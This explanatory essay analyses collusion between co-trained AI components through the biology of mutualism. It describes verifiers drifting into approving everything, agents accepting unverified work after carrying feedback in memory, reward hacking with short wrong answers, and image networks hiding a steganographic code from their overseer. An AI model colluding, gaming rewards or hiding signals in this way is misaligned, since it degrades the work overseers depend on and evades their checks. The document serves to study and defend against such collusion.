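# Collusion between co-trained AI components, analysed through the biology of mutualism

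## Co-trained AI components and the biology of mutualism

Developers often train or run AI models together. For example, one model writes answers and another grades them, or several agents (models that act through tools over many steps) check one another's work. The models can adapt to each other in ways that raise all their scores but make the work worse for the people who rely on it. This joint behaviour is collusion, even if no model intends it. Biologists have long studied a related problem in mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both, such as that between a bean plant and the bacteria in its roots. They want to know what keeps such partnerships going and what stops one side from exploiting the other.

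Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, ran into a simple version of the AI problem when they trained a single language model to do two jobs. As generator, it wrote responses to instructions with several requirements, such as exactly three bullet points and no use of a certain word. As verifier, it answered yes or no for each requirement, and the yes answers determined the generator's reward. Training could therefore raise the reward through better responses or a more lenient verifier. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a 541-prompt test marked by a program using fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps, even as the reward improved. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier comes to approve nearly everything. The same starting model reached 85.0% when it trained against a separate, fixed verifier.

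The generator and verifier are each a component, which means one trained part of an AI system. The developers are the overseer, which means the person, organisation or system that sets the training signal and whose goals the components should serve. Both roles did well on that signal, but the overseer ended up with a worse model than it started with. This is an extreme case because the two roles shared one set of weights (the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds), while two separate models are less closely linked.

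### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or another model gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

Sometimes a program can compute the reward, by running tests on a piece of code or comparing an answer with the known one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute. No program can tell whether a reply is helpful, so for tasks like that developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes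 the usual sequence: train a model to answer questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A verifier has a narrower job than a reward model. It judges whether an answer is correct or meets a requirement, and it may be a program or a learned model.

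*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines R as 1 when the verifier accepts a response and 0 when it rejects it, and training maximises the average of R. If the verifier accepts every correct response, this average is the share of responses that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. A policy with 60% correct responses and 20% wrong but accepted scores 0.8, and so does a policy with 30% correct and 50% wrong but accepted. The objective does not favour the first over the second. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without raising what it was supposed to measure, or while lowering it.

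Ground truth is a check of correctness that the components cannot influence, such as executing a program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting the tests among the ways an agent can exploit its training, so a test suite that an agent can edit is not ground truth for that agent. Judging by the reward curve alone, Dash and colleagues would have thought their training was succeeding. They could see their model getting worse only because the IFEval rules were outside the training loop.

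### Three arrangements

One good reason to train a generator and a verifier together is that a verifier trained only on the generator's earlier answers may judge its later ones badly. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions and to compare pairs of its own solutions, so that the verifier always practised on the generator's current output. They used verifiable rewards, and the model's first-attempt accuracy on coding problems improved by up to 8.7% over standard reinforcement learning. Co-training therefore does not always end as it did for Dash and colleagues. A related method is self-play, in which a model learns by playing against or alongside a copy of itself or another learner. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of Tool-R0, where one component generates tasks and another learns to solve them with tools.

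The second arrangement pairs a policy with a reward model. The evidence on co-adaptation, in which two components change in response to each other, is again mixed. *Cooper* (2025) describes a policy trained against a fixed reward model. Around step 120, its reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model kept learning alongside the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Adaptation closed the loopholes in that run, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can also entrench them, because a policy and its evaluator often converge on shared blind spots.

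In the third arrangement, several agents do the work and check each other. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solved a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete work log, but a message limit kept the log from arriving, so following the rules meant rejecting. The partner's work was usually correct, however, and the feedback marked rejecting correct work as wrong. The agents never colluded in the first episode, but they responded to the feedback, and across the whole run both accepted unverified work in 65.0% of episodes.

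### Weights and memory

Those two agents drifted into collusion without any change to their weights. Each wrote itself a private note after every episode and carried the notes forward. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's behaviour as P(y | C, θ), the probability of output y given a context C and weights θ. Reinforcement learning changes θ, whereas saved notes, skills and instructions change only C.

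Changing C can have a large effect. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only by building up a library of written skills scored up to 16.44 percentage points higher on new business tasks. Luo and colleagues show both routes in one system. Collusion built up through memory, and they then trained the weights against it. This training cut the collusion rate from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the agents kept their full memory and received feedback under the same rules.

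An overseer who wants to undo the damage can wipe or restrict a memory, though the agents then also lose the useful things they had learned. But a change in weights stays with the model after the run ends and goes into every copy of it.

### The puzzle of cheating

A mutualism is an interaction between species in which each has higher fitness than it would without the other. Fitness is roughly an organism's success in leaving surviving descendants. The host is usually the larger partner and houses or feeds the symbiont, which lives in or on it. The word "symbiont" doesn't imply a benefit. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* classifies a symbiont as a mutualist if it helps the host more than it harms it, and as a parasite if the harm is greater. It also cites evidence that each kind can evolve into the other.

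The standard examples come from plant roots. Plants feed some of the carbon compounds they make by photosynthesis to bacteria called rhizobia, which provide nitrogen in return. The rhizobia live in small swellings on the roots called nodules. Mycorrhizal fungi similarly trade phosphorus for carbon. A rhizobium that takes the carbon and withholds the nitrogen is cheating if it gains fitness by doing so. If it supplies little nitrogen and also reproduces poorly, it is merely a bad partner.

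In vertical transmission, a parent passes its symbionts to its offspring. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* describes how firebug mothers smear bacteria onto their eggs, and the young swallow them on hatching. In horizontal transmission, the host picks up its symbionts from the environment or from hosts other than its parents. A symbiont that spreads only through its host's offspring depends on the host's reproduction, so biologists often expect vertical transmission to favour mutualism. But *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* points out that many mutualists, including mycorrhizal fungi, spread horizontally. Strictly vertical transmission is uncommon. *The evolution of transmission mode* reports a count of 127 host-associated bacteria, of which 108 spread horizontally, 14 vertically and five both ways. Eleven of the 14 vertical ones were mutualists, so inheritance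 may still help mutualism.

It is puzzling that these mutualisms last at all. A symbiont uses resources to make nitrogen or phosphorus available to a plant, so one that provides less has more left for its own growth. If it still receives its full share of carbon, it should outgrow the symbionts that provide more until none of them remain.

Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, put this into a small model of two root symbionts that compete for one plant's carbon, C. Their growth rates are:

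- Mutualist: b(1 − s)C / (k + C) − d
- Nonmutualist: b(1 − f)C / (k + (1 − f)C) − d

Here b is the maximum birth rate, d is the death rate, s is the cost of helping, and k is a constant that sets how quickly growth levels off as carbon increases. The plant's fidelity, f, runs from 0, when both symbionts have equal access to the carbon, to 1, when only the mutualist gets any. When f is 0, the two expressions differ only by the factor (1 − s), so the nonmutualist grows faster whenever s is above 0. For the mutualist to persist, f must exceed bs / (b − d). With b at 1 and both s and d at 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.25. The plant can therefore lose a good deal of carbon to nonmutualists and still keep its mutualists, but it must give the mutualists better access.

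Cheating does occur in nature. Christian and Bever cite rhizobia that form useless nodules, and strains that help their hosts less and reproduce more. But cheating does not necessarily destroy the partnership, and cheaters and mutualists can coexist over long evolutionary periods.

Biologists have three standard explanations for why partners in a mutualism keep cooperating. In partner fidelity feedback, the two partners prosper or decline together, so a symbiont that gives its host too little soon suffers too, without any punishment. In sanctions, one partner penalises the other for how it has behaved since the interaction began, as when a plant sends less carbon to a symbiont that delivers little. In partner choice, an organism selects, refuses or replaces partners according to their quality.

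James Bull and William Rice separated partner fidelity from partner choice in 1991, and Joel Sachs and colleagues built both into a broader account in *The evolution of cooperation* (2004). Sanctions are similar to partner choice, since a host that starves a poor symbiont is in effect choosing after the partnership has begun. Biologists still dispute the boundaries between these mechanisms. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, argues that apparent partner choice at the level of the whole organism can be fidelity feedback among entities within it. Biologists also disagree about whether feedback alone can keep a mutualism stable. Some earlier work held that mutual benefit was too weak to do so, whereas *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* found stable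 partnerships with no other mechanism, at least under certain circumstances.

### Two relationships

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, comes closest to connecting this biology with AI. Mohseni uses a bargaining model in which the partners are humanity and the population of AI systems. He argues that as AI grows more capable, the relationship stays good for humans only while the AI remains sufficiently aligned with them, and that this alignment lasts only while misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. The argument concerns what AI does for people, not what AI components do for each other.

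A co-trained system contains both relationships, one between the components and one between the components and their overseer. Applying the biology to the relationship between components is an inference, because Dash and colleagues explain their result through shared weights and Luo and colleagues explain theirs through incentives. By a biologist's standards, the generator and verifier in *Soft-SVeRL* were excellent partners, but their lasting partnership harmed the overseer. Their success was linked, much as an inherited symbiont's is to its host's, and every lenient verdict raised the reward both were training for.

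In the game that Luo and colleagues studied, both agents share a reward that falls whenever either of them rejects correct work, so the agent that follows the rules lowers its partner's reward. Within the pair, that agent looks like the cheater because it seems to give less, although it is the only one doing what the overseer asked.

Whatever stabilises the relationship between components, such as a shared reward or a long history together, can therefore harm the overseer. The overseer needs separate safeguards, such as a check that neither component can influence or a penalty for approving work without evidence, even when these strain the partnership between components. But the components' relationship with each other and their relationship with the overseer can be compatible. The generator and verifier that Singh and colleagues trained were as tightly bound as the pair in *Soft-SVeRL*,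 but verifiable rewards tied them to correct answers as well as to each other.

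## What makes a partnership collusive

Closeness alone does not make a partnership collusive. A workable definition needs three conditions:

1. Mutual gain: each component earns more from the joint behaviour than from its best alternative.
2. Cost to the overseer: the overseer does worse than under some feasible alternative.
3. Partner dependence: the gain depends on how a partner has adapted, so a fresh partner reduces it.

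Earnings here are the rewards a component receives from the training signal. A fresh partner is a copy of the current partner from before the two components began adapting to each other. Any other replacement would also differ in skill and training, which could change the rewards for reasons unrelated to that adaptation.

The partner-dependence condition is met even if only one component depends on the other. In always-yes collapse, the generator's reward depends on a lenient verifier, and swapping in an earlier, stricter copy of the verifier would presumably reduce that reward. The verifier does not depend on the generator in the same way, since it would approve any generator's work.

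### A worked example

Suppose a generator answers ten hard questions. It can work carefully and get six right, or bluff and get two right. It adds the phrase "verified by substitution" to every bluff and never to a careful answer. The verifier can check the answers and approve only the correct ones, or it can approve any answer that contains the phrase.

Each component earns one point per approved answer. In total, the generator loses two points if it works carefully and the verifier loses two if it checks, as might happen under a penalty on long outputs. The overseer gains a point for each correct answer approved and loses one for each wrong answer approved.

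| Generator | Verifier | Generator earns | Verifier earns | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | Checks answers | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Works carefully | Looks for the phrase | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffs | Checks answers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bluffs | Looks for the phrase | 10 | 10 | −6 |

The partnership meets all three conditions when the generator bluffs and the verifier looks for the phrase. Both earn 10, more than either can get elsewhere in the table, while the overseer gets −6 when it could have had 6. The generator drops from 10 to 2 if the developers bring back an earlier verifier that checks answers, and the verifier drops from 10 to 0 if they instead bring back an earlier, careful generator.

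Neither component can reach collusion alone. When both work honestly, the generator's payoff falls from 4 to 2 if it begins to bluff, and the verifier's falls from 4 to 0 if it stops checking. But a little drift is enough to change these incentives. If the verifier relies on the phrase in a share q of rounds, the generator's average payoff is 4 − 6q for careful work and 2 + 8q for bluffing, so bluffing is better once q passes 1/7. Similarly, the verifier does better by looking for the phrase once the generator bluffs in more than 2/7 of rounds. After that, the more either component changes, the more the other gains by changing too.

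### Published definitions

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) compares two joint policies, each specifying how every agent behaves. A change from one to the other is weakly collusive if it gives at least two agents, the colluders, a higher expected return and every victim a lower one. It is strongly collusive if both joint policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The change shown in the table, from honest work to bluffing and phrase-spotting, is strongly collusive if the overseer counts as a victim with no actions to choose from.

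This definition has no equivalent of partner dependence. If two agents separately discovered the same bug in a scoring program, both would gain and the overseer would lose, so they would be weakly collusive even if they had never encountered each other.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to Foxabbott and colleagues' definition for other reasons. It needs a known utility for each agent, and language models may not have a coherent one. Rose and colleagues also think colluders must communicate, although observing a partner's past actions is enough. In their own definition, members of a group collude when they communicate and take harmful actions that they would not have taken otherwise. They would let the operator decide which actions are harmful. They often can't rerun events without the communication to see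 whether it caused the actions, so in practice they settle for a correlation.

The objection about utility matters less for co-trained components, because the developers have written down the reward. The communication requirement is close to partner dependence, but it involves removing a message, whereas partner dependence involves substituting a fresh partner, which removes what the original partner has learned.

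Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion by what it costs the overseer. Their agents divide up a shared task, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients, and a known function F scores the result. A coalition is collusive to degree Δ if

F(x\*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

where x\* is the best assignment and x̃ is the one that results from the coalition's choices. The difference is called regret. The best assignment is often unknown in practice, so x\* can be the outcome of normal operation instead.

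Regret alone does not show whether the colluders gained. In one hospital experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions to sabotage the task and accept losses themselves. When the coalition included the agent controlling shared supplies, normalised regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3, from a baseline of 0.04 to 0.09. This greatly harms the overseer, but without mutual gain it is sabotage, not collusion. Other coalitions that included this agent usually did better than the agents outside them, while regret stayed near the baseline. They took a larger share without lowering the total, which harms the overseer only if the overseer cares how the benefits are divided. To detect such cases, Nakamura and colleagues also report "coalition advantage", the amount by which the other agents' average regret exceeds the coalition's.

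In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel but only ordinary instructions. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because any rise counted and chance alone would produce one in about half the models. A language model that judged the messages found clearly more collusive talk in only two models. When the agents were instructed to maximise their own joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of 19.

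Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", in which agents used their messages to plan collusion but often chose non-collusive actions. They suggest that the agents may have coordinated badly, lacked a workable way to collude, or run into safeguards. Under a definition based on payoffs, a plan that the agents don't carry out is not collusion.

An older definition concerns rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other:

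J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards a policy earns under the two reward functions. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy (the reward actually used) and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 2, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The pair would not be hackable if the person rewarded both the attic and the bedroom.

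Such safe proxies are rare. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main result that, over a sufficiently large set of policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Over a finite set, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition.

The table contains a hackable pair, because one change raises each component's reward from 4 to 10 and lowers the overseer's from 6 to −6. Collusion implies such a pair if the components could have produced the alternative that was better for the overseer. But hackability means only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it or that it requires two components.

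A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), adds a baseline. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some base policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL* is a clear failure. But a run that improved the model's test score a little would pass, even if training against a fixed verifier would have improved it much more. Comparing the run with a feasible alternative catches that loss, but requires finding out what is feasible.

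### Cases that resemble collusion

In one-sided reward hacking, only one component adapts. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the sum of two fixed rewards, one for correct answers and one for short ones. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model replied "1". The correct answer is 4, but the reply was only eight tokens long, so it still earned the reward for brevity. A larger model solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when trained on the summed rewards, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only if the answer was correct. The overseer loses in such cases, but replacing it with a fresh copy changes nothing, because its rule is fixed and the copy would be identical. The same is true of the fixed reward model in *Cooper*.

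Two models can also share errors because they learned from the same data. If both have learned the same wrong formula, the verifier will approve the generator's mistakes from the start. Li and colleagues point out that even ensembles of reward models share systematic errors. A fresh copy of the verifier makes the same mistake, so the generator keeps its gain and there is no partner dependence. Shared errors may harm the overseer as much as collusion does, but the remedy is a differently trained verifier rather than an earlier one. Co-training can also enlarge a shared error, and a fresh partner then reveals only the part that co-training added.

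Collusion differs from useful cooperation in who benefits. Partners can come to depend on each other in either case. Two coding agents that have learned each other's conventions, for example, will work worse with new partners even if they aren't colluding. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion* defines the term as "undesired cooperation", and the essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that no neutral definition is available. Suppose a monitor catches an agent trying to hack a datacentre and reports it to a human, who shuts it down. From the agent's side, the monitor and the human have colluded against it. The essay is right that we have to choose whom to count as the victim. In a co-trained system the overseer is the easy choice, because the components are there to serve the overseer.

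In a plain training collapse, the components don't both gain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two language models together. One described another model's activations (its internal numerical states) in words, and the other tried to reconstruct the activations from the description. When both started as plain copies of the model under study, training was unstable and the descriptions were nonsense. If nonsense earns neither component a reward, the run has simply failed. In always-yes collapse, the reward went up, so it is not a plain collapse despite its name.

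### Leaving out intent

In ordinary speech, collusion is deliberate and usually secret. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps part of this meaning by requiring agents to coordinate "secretly". Foxabbott and colleagues drop both secrecy and intention, because the harm is the same without them and because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) follows Foxabbott and colleagues and defines collusion by the returns the agents actually get.

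Co-training gives a further reason, because weight updates can push a generator and a verifier into the bottom row of the table without either one representing a plan. An agent's words also don't reliably reveal a plan. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Secrecy is also a poor requirement for collusion. Commenters on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* discuss a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through a private message board. Some hold that collusion is by definition a secret agreement. Others reply that people readily called the incident collusion even though investigators found little sign that the agents tried to evade human detection.

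A definition based on payoffs still misses differences in intent. If an overseer blocks one way of colluding, a component that planned it may look for another, while a pair that drifted into it may stop, and their payoffs can be identical until then. The definition also ignores collusion that was planned but not carried out, although a plan that failed for lack of opportunity may succeed later. Overseers therefore have good reason to record evidence of planning as well, as Nakamura and colleagues do by scoring messages and actions separately.

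### Partnerships that harm a third party

In some biological partnerships, two parties benefit and a third may suffer. Comparing these partnerships with AI components is an inference, and none of the third parties trains its exploiters. But the cases show where the three conditions are hard to apply.

Aphids and similar insects drink a plant's sap and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. Ants eat the honeydew and guard the insects from predators. This apparent conspiracy against the plant often helps it. Styrsky and Eubanks (2007), in *Ecological consequences of interactions between ants and honeydew-producing insects*, found that the plant benefited in 73% of the 30 studies that had measured the effect on it. The ants also attacked other plant-eaters, which were often more damaging than the sap-feeders. Whether the partnership harms the plant therefore depends on what it is compared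 with. A plant with no insects might do best, but that may not be feasible. Partner dependence is also doubtful, since invasive ants readily tend sap-feeders with which they share no evolutionary history.

The Segregation Distorter complex in fruit flies fits much better, though its partners are genes on one chromosome rather than separate species. A male normally passes each of his two copies of a chromosome to about half his offspring. *The Selfish Segregation Distorter Gene Complex of Drosophila melanogaster* (Larracuente and Presgraves, 2012) describes how a chromosome carrying this complex reaches nearly all of them. One gene, *Sd*, disables sperm that carry a sensitive version of a DNA region called *Responder*. The distorting chromosome has an insensitive version, so its own sperm survive.

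Both parts of the complex gain from this, and the rival chromosome loses almost all its offspring through that male. The rest of the fly's genome can suffer too, because many distorting chromosomes kill or sterilise flies that inherit two copies. *Sd*'s dependence on its partner is unusually clear, because if chromosomes exchange segments and *Sd* ends up beside a sensitive *Responder*, it destroys the sperm that carry it. Inversions (reversed stretches of chromosome) make such exchanges rare and keep the successful combination together. Shared weights similarly tied the two roles together in *Soft-SVeRL*.

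The fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* causes a disease of rice seedlings with a toxin that stops plant cells from dividing. *Pathogenic fungus harbours endosymbiotic bacteria for toxin production* (Partida-Martinez and Hertweck, 2005) showed that bacteria living inside the fungus make the toxin. The bacteria get a home, the fungus gets weakened plants to feed on, and the disease harms the rice. This is an attack on an outsider rather than collusion, because the fungus and bacteria were never supposed to work for the rice, whereas a generator and verifier are supposed to work for their overseer.

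This partnership also complicates the test with a fresh partner. Partida-Martinez and colleagues later found that the fungus cannot form spores without its bacteria, so removing them stops ordinary reproduction as well as toxin production. In an AI system, a fresh partner might likewise lower the reward by disrupting honest work, so the overseer should measure ground-truth performance before and after the swap.

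### A hidden code between image networks

An early AI case comes close to meeting all three conditions. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained two image networks together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turned photographs into maps and network G turned maps into photographs. Two further networks pushed the outputs to look realistic. A consistency loss penalised F and G whenever an image came back changed from a round trip:

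‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. F was meant to put the information G needed into the map's visible content. But many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so the visible content alone isn't enough to recover the original. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey.

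F had hidden the missing detail in a faint, fine-grained pattern that G had learned to decode. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

Both networks gained, because the hidden pattern gave them a lower loss than maps without it could. The overseer lost little if they needed only realistic-looking maps, but could have had better results if they needed faithful translations. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) describes defences that reduced the hidden signal and improved translation quality. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports that filtering the signal out of generated microscope images improved the performance of a separate network that marked cell nuclei.

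Chu and colleagues did not pair either network with a new partner. They found that, as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make G produce a chosen photograph, and they describe G as "cooperating". An earlier G would therefore probably decode F's pattern less well. The noise and compression tests can't confirm this, because they damage the message without changing the partner. CycleGAN is probably a case of collusion, but its partner dependence is inferred rather than tested.

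A similar question arises with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paired language models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the method on a small model, first training the describing component on either plausible or deliberately false descriptions. After joint training, the pair that began with false descriptions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for the normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its two components therefore gained nothing together over the normal pair.

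The normal pair is more troubling because its reconstruction score rose from 61% to 70% during joint training, while the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the opposite trend in three Claude models, whose descriptions became more informative, so the problem may depend on the model or the amount of training data.

Implausible text could carry so much information in two ways. The descriptions usually quote the last word of the original passage correctly, and that word may be enough for a good reconstruction. Or the false statements may form a code that only the trained partner can read. A fresh reconstructor could use the quoted word but not the code, so swapping one in would help show whether the pair is colluding.

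## Generators and verifiers rewarded by the same approval

Partner fidelity feedback, in which partners prosper or fail together, can depend on how a symbiont spreads. Suppose every offspring inherits its parent's symbiont. A host with a mild symbiont has ten offspring, while a host with a harsher one, which takes more from it, has six. If symbionts can spread only from parent to offspring, the mild one gains ten new hosts and the harsher one six. But if faster growth also lets the harsher one infect eight unrelated hosts, it gains fourteen and spreads more than the mild one despite harming its host.

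### Experiments on how symbionts spread

Biologists can test this reasoning by controlling how a symbiont spreads. James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice did this in 1991 with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They forced the phages to pass only from a bacterium to its descendants. The phages evolved to do less harm and lost the ability to spread to unrelated bacteria.

In 2006, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox reported a similar experiment on the upside-down jellyfish, which houses algae. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, the algae in one treatment had to infect unrelated jellyfish, while those in the other passed from parent to offspring. The algae that spread by infection multiplied faster inside their hosts, and those hosts grew and reproduced less.

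The project compared partner fidelity and partner choice as explanations for cooperation. In the experiment, the jellyfish did not keep the infectious algae cooperative by rewarding the helpful ones or punishing the cheats, so choice alone was not enough. But these algae normally spread by infection and still cooperate in the wild, so fidelity can't be the whole explanation either.

An inherited partner isn't always beneficial, as the few inherited parasites in *The evolution of transmission mode* show. Partners that benefit each other because their fates are linked can still harm outsiders, as the fungus and its bacteria do when they attack rice seedlings.

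An overseer can be harmed in the same way if a generator and a verifier both earn reward whenever the verifier approves an answer. We can show how with arithmetic, without using the biology.

### Two ways to earn approval

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average reward is then

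R = a·s + (1 − a)·f

Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The reward is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The table shows several ways to raise it.

| Change | Accuracy | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Better answers | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| More lenient judging | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
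| Approves everything | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Approves everything, worse answers | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At the start, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds s − f = 0.6 points of reward, while an extra point of leniency towards wrong answers adds 1 − a = 0.4. But leniency reduces the value of accuracy. Once the verifier accepts more than half of the wrong answers, s − f drops below 0.4, and further leniency adds more reward than further accuracy. When the verifier accepts everything, extra accuracy adds no reward. A less accurate model also gains more from leniency, because more of its answers are wrong.

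These are rewards per percentage point, and training may change one quantity much more easily than the other. Saying yes more often is probably easier to learn than answering hard questions better.

The same two routes appear in the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and v(x, y) the probability that it then approves that answer. Both depend on the same weights, θ. Differentiating the average approval gives

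∇R = E[v(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇v(x, y)]

where E is an average over the model's own answers. The left-hand term makes approved answers more likely, and so improves the answers as far as the judge is accurate. The right-hand term makes the judge approve more of the answers that the model already gives. This leniency term is zero if the verifier is a separate model with fixed weights.

Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a fixed number, which leaves out the leniency term. The term returns if training also reinforces the verdicts that led to a high reward. Even without that term, training on the answers can change the verdicts, because the same weights produce both.

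### Always-yes collapse and its remedies

In the unprotected run of *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash and colleagues trained both roles together on the verifier's own signal. They started from Command R7B, a small language model. Another model had already turned each training prompt into a checklist for the verifier, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions.

Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the 19-point fall in the model's IFEval score. One is "gradient coupling", their term for how one set of weights mixes the two routes to approval. The other is that the generator and verifier roles start with the same biases, so the model may overrate the answers it most readily writes. The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers call the fall "consistent with" always-yes collapse, but do not report how often the verifier approved unmet requirements as training went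 on.

Their other runs show that an inaccurate verifier is not enough to cause a collapse. One separate, fixed verifier, GPT-OSS-20B, approved 87% of the requirements that responses had met and 28% of those they had not met. These rates are close to those in the example above, though they are for single requirements rather than whole answers. Training against this verifier still raised the test score to 84.2%.

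In the most informative comparison, Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting model as the verifier. The copy had the same initial biases as the generator, but it could not become more lenient. After 200 steps the score was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. The shared biases did not make the model worse, though they may explain why it didn't improve, since stronger fixed verifiers produced large gains over the same number of steps.

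Dash and colleagues then tried to make self-verification safe with four additions:

- **Gold examples.** The model also trains as a verifier on responses with known labels for each requirement.
- **Repeated votes.** The verifier judges each requirement several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Replayed examples.** The verifier trains on the generator's recent responses, using its own votes as labels when they are clear enough. With eight votes, a yes label needs at least six yes votes and a no label needs at most three.
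- **A penalty on yes votes.** The penalty applies when a response has failed overall but the verifier gave some of its requirements a yes vote.

| Training | Test score after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Gold examples, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

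The penalty directly opposes the leniency term. Dash and colleagues derived it by asking how to adjust a verifier so that the best generator for that verifier would produce answers known to be good. The resulting gradient raises approval of those good answers and lowers approval of the generator's own answers. The second part is essentially the leniency term with its sign reversed. They apply it only to selected failures, because applying it everywhere could suppress approval of real successes. An overly strong penalty may do the same, which would fit the improvement they saw when they weakened it.

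All four protected runs improved on the starting model, but they lasted 100 steps, compared with 400 for the unprotected run. The protected runs therefore don't show that the safeguards keep working over longer training. All four also used both gold examples and a penalty, so it is unclear whether either safeguard would be enough alone.

The gold examples are the only addition that brings in information from outside the model. Replayed labels and the penalty both depend on the verifier's own votes. If the verifier has already become lenient, replay may teach it to stay lenient, and fewer responses will count as failures for the penalty to act on. An overseer should be wary of dropping the gold examples to save money, even if the other safeguards seem to be working.

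### Paying both roles for being right

Singh and colleagues also trained one model for both roles in *V1*, but neither role earned anything for approval. The generator earned 1 if its program passed every ground-truth test and 0 otherwise. The verifier saw two programs and gave each a score, v, between 0 and 1. Its reward depended on how close the scores came to the truth, y, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one:

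r = ½ Σ 𝟙(|v − y| ≤ 0.2) · (1 − |v − y|)

The sum is over the two programs. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise, so a score further away gets no reward.

Singh and colleagues added this threshold to prevent what they call the "safe bet" collapse, in which the verifier scores everything at 0.5. Without the threshold, a verifier that can't tell a correct program from a wrong one gets an average reward of 0.5 whether it guesses or scores both at 0.5, and scoring both at 0.5 carries no risk. With the threshold, middling scores get no reward, while guesses still average 0.5. The verifier must therefore commit to a judgement, which training can then improve.

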